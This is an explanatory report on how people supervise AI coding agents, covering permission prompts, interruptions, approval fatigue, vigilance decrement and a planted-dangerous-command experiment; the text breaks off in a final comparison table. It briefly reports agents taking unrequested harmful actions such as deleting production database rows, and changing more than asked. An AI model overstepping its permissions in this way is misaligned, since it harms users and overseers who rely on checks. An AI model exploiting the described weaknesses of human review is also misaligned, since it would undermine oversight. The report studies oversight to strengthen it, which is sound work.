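# Keeping a person in charge of an AI agent's work: interruptions, attention and the pull of the model's recommendations

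## What supervising an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running a program, editing a file, searching the web or sending a message. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses much the same definition. A chatbot without tools returns text that a person must then act on, while an agent can take that step itself and may work for minutes or hours before it stops. Supervising an agent means deciding what it may do, answering its questions and checking its work.

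With most agents, the supervisor is also the user. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) emphasize that this person has to grant permissions, judge each step and foresee what it might lead to while trying to get something done. Unlike a power station operator whose whole job is to watch the plant, someone who uses an agent has to supervise it alongside their own task.

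### Tool calls and turns

A tool call is one action that an agent takes through a tool. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, makes a series of these calls. The program sends the model the person's request and a list of the available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which may be a report of finished work or a question for the person.

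A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the person and the agent's next stop. It can include a single tool call or, as Bolin notes, hundreds. Anthropic's developer kit documentation uses the word more narrowly, for each pass through the cycle. In its example, an agent asked to fix some failing tests runs the tests, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again, then reports success. That makes four turns in the narrow sense and one in the wide sense. From here on, "turn" has the wide sense, which is more useful for supervision because it reflects how long a person leaves the agent alone.

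### A working day with an agent

The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer who maintains a web shop has an agent add monthly subscription billing. In an eight-hour day, the agent makes 200 tool calls, raises 60 permission prompts, asks 8 clarifying questions and presents one plan. It therefore asks for the developer's attention 69 times, about once every seven minutes, while 140 tool calls run without a prompt.

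A **permission prompt** asks the person to allow or refuse one action before it runs. In the billing job, most of the 60 prompts would concern actions such as installing a payment library, editing the checkout page or changing the database. The prompt shows the action, and the person judges only whether it is safe and belongs to the job. Besides yes and no, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its agent software lists three other replies: approving with changes, refusing and suggesting something better, and approving with a rule that lets matching actions skip the prompt next time. The last reply has the widest effect because it also applies to actions the person has not yet seen.

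The number of prompts depends on the settings. OpenAI's Codex can ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to leave its sandbox (a closed-off area that limits which files and networks a command can reach), or never ask. Settings that let actions run without asking the person are generally called auto-approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to start in a manual mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that the default had changed to a mode in which a second model checks actions in the person's place and blocks the risky ones. Most interactive sessions in current versions start in this mode, according to Anthropic's documentation. The developer in the example has kept manual approval on.

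**Clarifying questions.** The agent asks a clarifying question when it lacks information or the request left a choice open. For example, it might ask whether a failed card payment should end a subscription at once or after a few retries. The code doesn't settle this, so the developer has to supply a fact or preference about the shop and its customers. In Claude Code, the model writes both the question and the possible answers. Anthropic's format allows one to four questions at a time, with two to four options each, and an application can add a free-text field. A recommended option is one the agent marks as its own preference. Even without such a mark, the person chooses from a list the model wrote, which may not include a good answer. Auto mode steers the model towards carrying on without asking, in which case it makes choices like the one about failed cards without the developer.

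**Plan approval.** The person accepts or rejects a proposed course of work before it starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, but it normally cannot edit the source code until the person approves. *Waypoint* (2026) presents a planning tool that sets out a plan's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria (the conditions that the finished work must meet) for review. Any of these can be flawed. The billing plan may wrongly assume that every customer has a stored card, keep subscription records in a table that the shop's accounting software cannot read, or set criteria so weak that broken billing would pass them. It may also leave out refunds. This is the day's only plan approval, and it requires more thought than any other request.

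Approving a plan settles both the design and how closely the developer will watch the agent build it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer can approve the plan and let the agent run in auto mode, approve it and review each edit by hand, or keep planning.

**User interruption.** The person can stop the agent while it works, without waiting for a request from it. The developer glances at the running output, sees the agent rewriting the checkout for ordinary one-off orders, and stops it. Anthropic's list of common reasons for interrupting includes missing technical context, an agent that is slow or doing too much, and requirements that change midway. Interruption depends on attention more than any other form of control does, because the person has to notice unaided that something is going wrong.

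At the end of a turn, the agent returns work that the model has judged complete, as Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes, and the person reviews it. The developer reads the changed code, runs the tests and takes out a trial subscription to check that the work does what the shop needs, including things nobody wrote down. Software is comparatively easy to check this way because a reviewer can run it and compare versions before release. Anthropic cautions that verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Review after the fact also comes too late for some errors. Claude Code saves restore points for the files it edits, but going back to one may not undo what a shell command changed, according to Anthropic's glossary, and it can't reverse a charge to a customer's card.

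### How attention and judgement slip

People who supervise machines can show automation bias, which researchers described long before there were AI agents. It means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice. For example, the agent recommends cutting off access the moment a customer cancels, and the developer agrees, although the shop's terms promise access until the end of the paid month. An omission error is missing a problem the machine did not flag, as when the agent's summary leaves out that a retried payment can go through twice and the developer never looks for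 it.

Mitchell and colleagues define the bias more narrowly, as accepting a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, which leaves out omissions. This seems too narrow for agents, because the developer never sees most of the 200 tool calls. Following a recommendation is not in itself a sign of bias, since an agent that is right nineteen times in twenty deserves a good deal of trust. Trust becomes bias when it exceeds what the agent's record supports, or when it stays the same even though a case looks odd.

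Anchoring is the pull of a first value or suggestion on a later judgement. It can come from a colleague's first guess as well as from a machine. Mitchell and colleagues write that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. The proposed billing plan includes three payment retries over a week, and the developer, who had no number in mind, spends the review weighing three against four and never asks whether the shop should retry at all.

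People become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called vigilance decrement. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites Mackworth's 1950 work as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A developer who has been watching an agent's output for an hour might therefore miss a line showing that the agent is working on the live customer database instead of the test copy.

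Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to requests after many approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for people who no longer look closely at what they are approving. For example, a developer who has approved fifty-one prompts in a day might approve a similar-looking fifty-second without noticing that it would delete a table of real orders. The outcome resembles that of a vigilance decrement, which occurs under nearly opposite conditions, when someone monitors a screen that rarely requires a response.

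In research on automation, *complacency* means checking an automated system too little because it seems to be working. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, finds that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A developer who answers email between prompts divides their attention in this way. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

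### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's paper is about process plants and, to a lesser extent, flight decks, where computers had taken over much of the control by the early 1980s. Bainbridge argues that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and so automate as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

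Operators need skill to take over from an automatic system, but they lose that skill when they only watch it work. Someone who used to run a plant by hand loses the fine timing. Their knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work this out, but an operator who must step in quickly doesn't have that time. When the automatic system fails, something unusual is probably happening, so the operator needs above-average skill and a below-average workload but is unlikely to have either.

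Monitoring is also unreliable, because operators stop paying attention to a quiet display. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when those fail. Managers can require the operator to keep a log, but the operator can copy figures into it without taking them in, just as a person can press "approve" without considering the decision. A more basic problem is that the plant has a computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator has to check it. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can judge only whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable in general, and called the task impossible. The problem looked likely to get worse, because the first automated plants relied on skills that their operators had learned by running plants by hand, and later operators would not have had that practice.

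Mitchell and colleagues apply these points to agents in a position paper, summing them up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Not everything carries over. Bainbridge's operators often had to keep up with a process they could not pause, and the 1983 paper ends by granting that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. A coding agent can wait at a prompt for as long as the developer likes. The points about skill and knowledge apply better to agents. Suppose the new billing system runs well for six months and then charges four hundred customers twice. That problem goes to the developer, who approved the code but did not write it, and who has had little practice with payment code since.

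### Three questions

Keeping a person in charge of an agent's work raises three questions. The first is how much one person can supervise, including whether 60 prompts a day are too many and what happens with several agents at once. The second is whether the person still decides when an agent marks one answer as recommended, or simply accepts the recommendation. The third is how review goes wrong when the model proposes a whole design, and what helps. Most of the direct evidence comes from coding agents, because software engineers were the first to use agents at scale. On some points the better experiments are in medicine, data labelling or psychology, and their results apply only to the extent that the decisions studied resemble a developer's.

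## Counting how often agents stop and people step in

To judge whether 60 permission prompts a day are too many, a team needs to know how many its developers normally get and how they answer them. Few teams keep such records. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% reported logging or auditing the agent's actions. The companies that make the agents have far more data. A team can compare its own counts with the ones these companies publish, and it will meet many of the same problems in counting.

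### How long agents run

Anthropic's February 2026 study covers millions of interactions from two sources. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow a session from start to finish. On its public API, which other companies use to build on Claude, it could see only separate tool calls, so it randomly sampled 998,481 of them. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the transcripts, and Claude sorted the data into categories.

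The median length of a Claude Code turn, including turns the user cut short, stayed near 45 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with better models.

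A team that tracked only the median would have missed this. The two lengths also need different supervision, because a developer can watch for 45 seconds, but someone who comes back after 45 minutes may have to reconstruct dozens of steps.

### Why auto-approval and interruptions rise together

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. It seems odd that people would trust the agent more and also interrupt it more often.

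Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 9 turns out of 100. A newcomer who approves every action might refuse four of the bad steps at a permission prompt and interrupt the other five. An experienced user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt all nine. The interruption rate goes from 5% to 9%, although both people caught the same mistakes. (These numbers are invented to fit the published rates.)

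There are other possible reasons. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. If their turns are longer, they also have more chances to object in each one. Users with 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the beginning. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had started about five a day, which is unusual.

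The rise in interruptions is decent evidence that experienced users still watch the agent. We can't use it to estimate how much they miss, because an interruption rate includes only the problems that somebody noticed.

Anthropic's internal figures at first seem to show the opposite. Between August and December 2025, human interventions per session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) had also reported that the number of actions the agent took between human inputs rose from about 10 to about 20 in six months. Fewer interventions could mean that the agent improved or that people paid less attention. The higher success rate supports the first explanation, though Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded.

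### What the stops are for

Anthropic had Claude group the reasons behind 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 user interruptions. These were the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
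| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The person had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | The person wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements midway | 5% |

In the largest group of stops, the agent had worked out the options before it consulted anyone. Another third of the stops came from missing test results, diagnostic information or access, which a team can often supply in advance. People who had got what they needed or wanted to take over made 14% of the interruptions, so not every interruption should be counted as a caught error.

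In the survey by Wu and colleagues, as in Anthropic's data, people step in more often over the direction of the work than over danger. Among the respondents, 65% said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, 51% because it has changed more than they asked, and 34% because of a risky or destructive command. These percentages can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because they are shares of developers answering from memory, while Anthropic's are shares of interruptions.

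Studies disagree on whether the agent or the person stops the work more often. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers chose to make public, found that people interrupted more often. In its Claude Code sessions, people interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and the agent asked in about 3%. The difference may be partly due to definitions. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification is a call to Claude Code's question tool, while Anthropic had Claude judge why each turn ended, which could also count a question typed at the end of an ordinary message.

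Baumann and colleagues also looked at what people wrote after a turn had ended. About 46% of prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something had failed, roughly ten times the rate of interruptions. The figure is approximate because a small model labelled the prompts, and it agreed with human labels on which ones were pushback only 79% of the time. Still, a team that counts only interruptions will miss most of the times its developers correct the agent.

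People push back on plans more often than on single actions. In the same logs, the tool call that ends planning made up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Some of the interruptions in the public logs may be plan rejections, which is a good reason to record the two separately.

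### Human involvement outside Claude Code

On the public API, 73% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest work, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex work, such as writing a compiler. One might hope for more human involvement in complex work. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

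All three percentages are upper bounds. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, for instance when a person's message was only material for the agent to analyse. A person who was "in the loop in some way" also may not have approved the action in question. Because Anthropic sampled tool calls, a job with a thousand calls counts a thousand times as much as a job with one.

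### Who makes the decisions

A person who stops an agent often may still decide less than one who stops it only twice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, published in June 2026, tries to measure the decisions themselves in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

A model read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions in it. It classified each as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and attributed it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

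The gap arises because a prompt usually states a goal and perhaps an approach, but leaves the details open. Each prompt in the study led to about ten actions on average, and each action involves small choices that the person never mentioned. In the billing job, the developer might make 7 of 10 planning decisions, such as charging monthly and leaving existing orders alone, and 8 of 40 execution decisions. The combined figure, 15 of 50 or 30%, would hide that the developer made most of the choices about what to build.

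The amount of work per prompt varied with who was making the decisions. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions itself. The number of actions also varied with expertise. Users whom the model rated as novices at the task set off about five actions per prompt, and experts about 12. A long run of actions can therefore come from a user who has handed over the planning or one who knows exactly what to ask for.

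Crediting each decision to either the person or the agent is crude. If the agent proposes three schedules for retrying a failed card payment and the developer picks the one it recommends, the developer made the choice, but the agent wrote the options and pushed one of them. A simple percentage also gives naming a file the same weight as deciding to leave out refunds. The 70% is best read as the share of planning decisions that passed through the person, who did not necessarily come up with them.

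### Newer counts and other vendors

Both Anthropic studies cover only Anthropic's users, and Anthropic's own models labelled the data. The studies also predate August 2026, when automatic review became Claude Code's default. Before then, people running sessions without approval prompts had usually chosen to turn them off, but now they may just have left the settings alone. The rise from 20% to over 40% therefore can't serve as a baseline for current sessions.

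Even the older figures probably understate how much work agents did without a person's approval. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands skip the permission prompt. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, so even a session classed as manual can run with very few prompts.

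Other sources report fairly similar numbers of tool calls per user message. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed traces from 3.2 million users of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, in June 2026. Sessions averaged 6.1 user turns and 43.6 tool calls, or about seven calls per turn, according to *87% Agent, 13% Human* (2026), a summary of their paper. The medians were much lower, at 3 turns and 13 calls, because a few very long sessions raise the averages. *TraceLab* (2026), a set of about 4,300 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, gives 10.8 calls per request, and the totals in *SWE-chat* come to just under nine. Together with Anthropic's figure of about ten, these sources give a range of seven to eleven across several products, which is probably the most dependable baseline available.

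Reported durations vary more, largely because each source measures them differently. The median Claude Code turn in *SWE-chat* lasted about 20 seconds, less than half of Anthropic's figure. *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code customers by the software company Jellyfish, reports a median session of one minute, but its formula adds a minute to every duration, so one minute is the shortest possible result. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. They added overlapping turns together and included gaps of up to 30 minutes, so a short wait for a person's answer can count as agent work.

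### What a team should log

It is safer to log events with their times and work out the durations and rates later, since a team can then change a definition without losing its history. The useful events are these:

- **Each tool call:** the action, the permission setting in force, and whether the call ran automatically, under a rule the person had written, or after a prompt.
- **Each request to the person:** its kind, when it appeared, when the person answered and what they answered. For a question, the log should also keep the options, any recommended option and the one the person chose.
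- **Each user interruption:** the last action before it and a few words on the reason.
- **Each finished turn:** whether the person's next message accepted the work, corrected it or reported a failure, and any error that turned up later.

Suppose the log of the billing day shows 20 turns and the other figures below, which are invented like the rest of the example. Here, a permission prompt pauses a turn but doesn't end it.

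| Count | Billing day | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 200 | 10 per turn |
| Permission prompts | 60 | 30% of tool calls |
| Prompts refused | 2 | 3% of prompts |
| Turns ending in a clarifying question | 8 | 40% of turns |
| Turns ending in a plan for approval | 1 | 5% of turns |
| Turns the developer interrupted | 2 | 10% of turns |
| Turns ending in finished work | 9 | 45% of turns |
| Finished turns the developer then corrected | 4 | 44% of finished turns |
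| Time spent answering requests | 48 minutes | 10% of an eight-hour day |

Permission prompts make up 60 of the 69 requests, but at 20 seconds each they take only 20 of the 48 minutes. The eight questions take two minutes each and the plan takes 12 minutes. Halving the number of prompts would save the developer the ten minutes spent answering 30 of them, plus the time it takes to return to other work after each one.

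Ten tool calls per turn and a 10% interruption rate are close to the published figures. But the agent asked questions in 40% of turns, far more than the 3% that Baumann and colleagues counted, so the developer should look at what it asked. If it asked for the password to a test account, or for a rule that the shop's terms already state, the developer can put that in the instructions next time. If it asked what should happen to a customer whose card fails, it was right to stop.

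It is usually best to compare a developer's counts with the same developer's counts from an earlier week, because a team average would mix people who supervise in quite different ways. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy people said they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of activity explained only 2.1%.

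The log must include the permission setting for the same reason. Suppose the developer switches to auto mode the following week, and over a similar day the prompts fall from 60 to 3 while the developer interrupts four turns instead of two. The extra interruptions don't necessarily mean the agent got worse, because on the first day the developer had also stopped it four times, twice by refusing a prompt and twice by interrupting.

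## How many approvals a person can judge before attention fails

In the log of the billing day, the developer refused 2 of 60 permission prompts. The agent may have asked to do only two things it shouldn't have, or the developer may have stopped reading. We can't tell which from the log, because nobody knows how many of the 58 approved actions were dangerous. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting a dangerous command and counting how many people stop it.

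### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

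The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it let through. Both stopped 137, and neither stopped the remaining 110. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's blocks would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The overall rate of 13.6% is fairly precise, since chance would move it by only about two percentage points either way in a group this size. The 5% is less certain because it is based on fewer testers. If the catch rate stayed between 5% and 17% throughout, at most about 300 testers can have met the dangerous command after 50 prompts, because a larger group would have pulled the overall rate below 13.6%. That means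 the 5% is based on about 15 refusals at most, and the true figure could easily be 3% or 8%.

Anthropic compares these results with real work, where Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts (Anthropic gave the figure as 93% in an earlier article). It takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The rate alone is weak evidence of reflexive approval, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of all commands. Users reject plans much more often, so they are willing to say no, but a plan also gives them far more to disagree with. The experiment is much better evidence because every tester faced a prompt with a known right answer.

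### Would developers do better on their own code?

A wrong approval couldn't delete the testers' own files, and some may have assumed, correctly, that the test environment was safe. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. By that account, developers should catch more than 13.6% on a system they care about. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

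Survey answers give some reason to doubt that higher stakes make people much more careful. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Developers on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. People who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of those who didn't). That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear of more problems and click through more prompts.

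Anthropic also studied real work by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model rated how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This suggests that manual approval fails outside test environments too. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Many users had also written rules that let broad classes of commands skip the prompt, so some of the harmful actions in "manual" sessions may never have been shown to a person for approval.

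Anthropic had a product to justify, and it decided what to test and what to report, although a miscount is unlikely because the outside vendor recorded the approvals. Anthropic's choices matter most for the comparison with auto mode. If the planted commands were of the kinds that auto mode's check was built to catch, the 89% figure would overstate how well it does on other dangers. The human result depends on how obvious the danger was to the people who saw the commands. The announcement calls them professional testers, while Anthropic's chart of the results calls them developers. Someone who rarely uses a command line might not recognise a command that any developer would call clearly dangerous.

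### Did anyone's attention fall?

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Suppose, using numbers invented to match the result, that half the testers read every prompt, catch 29% of dangerous commands and rarely reach a fiftieth prompt, while the other half click straight through and catch 5%. Early in a session, the two halves together catch 17%. After 50 prompts, almost everyone left is a fast clicker and the catch rate is about 5%, although nobody's attention has changed. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to test the same people early and late.

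Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands. A tester who refused every seventh prompt without reading any of them would catch about 14% of the dangerous ones. If testers refused safe commands about 3% of the time, as real users do with prompts in general, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one, which would mean they were reading some of the prompts.

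The missing figure also makes the fall harder to interpret. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse this kind of task, separates two reasons for missing a signal. The person may have low sensitivity, meaning they can't tell signals from everything else, or a strict criterion, meaning they want a lot of evidence before reporting one. Researchers measure sensitivity as d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average signal and the average non-signal, and they need both the catch rate and the false alarm rate to calculate it.

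Suppose that early in a session, testers caught 17% of dangerous commands and wrongly refused 3% of safe ones. Their d′, which measures how well they tell the two apart, would be 0.93. If the catch rate later fell to 5% and wrong refusals fell to 0.5%, d′ would still be 0.93, so the testers would be just as good at spotting danger but less willing to refuse. If the catch rate fell to 5% while wrong refusals stayed at 3%, d′ would drop to 0.24, which is close to guessing. Giving testers a reason to expect danger might help in the first case, while in the second they would need a break or a clearer prompt.

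### Vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British radar observers flying over the Bay of Biscay missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built the clock test. Observers watched a pointer that moved one step every second and had to report when it skipped a step, which happened roughly once every two minutes. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a book chapter on this research, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In many later studies, the whole decline took place within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it within the first 15. Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that a half-hour break brought a full recovery.

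The vigilance decrement, a fall in detection after a fairly good start, resembles Anthropic's result. But it applies better to a developer watching an agent's output scroll past than to one answering permission prompts, because Mackworth's signals vanished almost at once, while a prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports the psychologist Donald Broadbent's conclusion that detection doesn't decline when signals stay visible. The decrement also depends on minutes spent watching, whereas Anthropic counted prompts. Fifty prompts would take most of the day at the billing developer's pace but perhaps half an hour with a busier agent.

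Klein and Feltmate also describe a long dispute over whether people on watch lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion. Studies from the 1960s and 1970s mostly found a stricter criterion. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a loss of sensitivity in most of them, but more recent work has questioned that result. The dispute has lasted partly because false alarms are so rare in many of these studies that researchers can't measure sensitivity well. An experiment on permission prompts could easily have the same problem.

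### Habituation to warnings

Habituation means responding less to something that keeps happening without consequences. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on approval design for agents, summarizes security research from before agents. That research found that few people read or understand the permission screens that appear when they install software, and that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. A warning's design greatly affects how well it works, so habituation is stronger for some warnings than for others.

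Some of the better measurements come from medicine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of on-screen alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The doctors' response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues found no such decline when they tracked six newly launched reminders themselves, so habituation over months occurs only in some settings.

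The decline in attention, where it occurs, can carry over from one day to the next. A developer who has approved test runs for six months without incident will probably approve the first one on Monday without reading it. If habituation builds up this way, experienced users should have a low catch rate from the start of a session, while new users' catch rate should fall gradually over weeks. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly said that they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure.

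People can also approve a dangerous command after reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and traced 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, so even a rested reviewer would miss that approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

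### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays that contained a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. In a game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players found items that appeared in more than 1% of cases 92% of the time, but found the 30 kinds that each appeared in less than 0.15% of cases only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A dangerous command that appears once in 1,000 prompts would be in the rarest group.

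This research fits permission prompts better than vigilance research does. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A permission prompt stays up in the same way. But spotting a shape in a picture differs from working out what a command will do, so the percentages won't carry over directly.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may stop searching sooner, or want more evidence before they report a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that they mentally disengage from the task. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) showed that people often answer too quickly and can catch the mistake if they are allowed to correct their last response. A developer may likewise press "yes"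 and see the problem a moment later, but by then the agent may already have run the command.

Rarity mainly predicts a low catch rate from the start, but only in people who already know that targets are rare. People in a new setting have to learn this. After five safe prompts, a tester can't rule out that one in ten is dangerous. After 50, the tester can be fairly sure that it isn't, because a run of 50 safe prompts would happen only about once in 200 times at that rate. The fall in Anthropic's experiment could therefore come from people learning what to expect rather than getting tired. If so, a break wouldn't undo that learning, and an experienced user would begin each day near the 5%.

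Most attempts to reduce these misses, including making people wait before they answer, have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports fewer misses after mixing extra displays with known targets into the task. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones.

### Overridden clinical alerts

Hospital software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. Ancker and colleagues cite override rates of 49% to 96%. For drug allergy alerts at two large medical centres, the override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*.

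An override doesn't show that the doctor was tired or careless. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists several good reasons for one, such as a duplicate message or an exception the clinician already knows about. Likewise, the 97% approval rate doesn't show that the people giving approval were tired or careless.

Ancker and colleagues examined which kinds of workload affect clinicians' responses, using almost 1.6 million alerts and reminders sent to 112 clinicians. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. If that held over three additional reminders, acceptance would drop to about a third of its earlier level (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the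 same patient. The number of patients or visits in a year made no measurable difference. The study compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have had sicker patients, although the analysis adjusted for that.

For agents, this suggests that a person would pay less attention to ten prompts in one burst, eight of them nearly identical, than to ten spread over an afternoon. The data show no daily total at which clinicians stop paying attention.

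### Experiments with AI agents

Nobody seems to have repeated Anthropic's experiment with other developers and a different agent. The nearest independent test is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which adults from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. In one group, 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants blocked those seven actions 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions the task required 94.1% of the time.

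*EduPanel* (2026) had experts check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. It isn't a test of permission prompts, but it reports both of the rates that a reader needs. The three studies compare as follows:

| Study | Share of items that were bad | Bad items caught | Good items wrongly refused or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | 7 of 18 actions (39%) | 59.6% | 5.9% |
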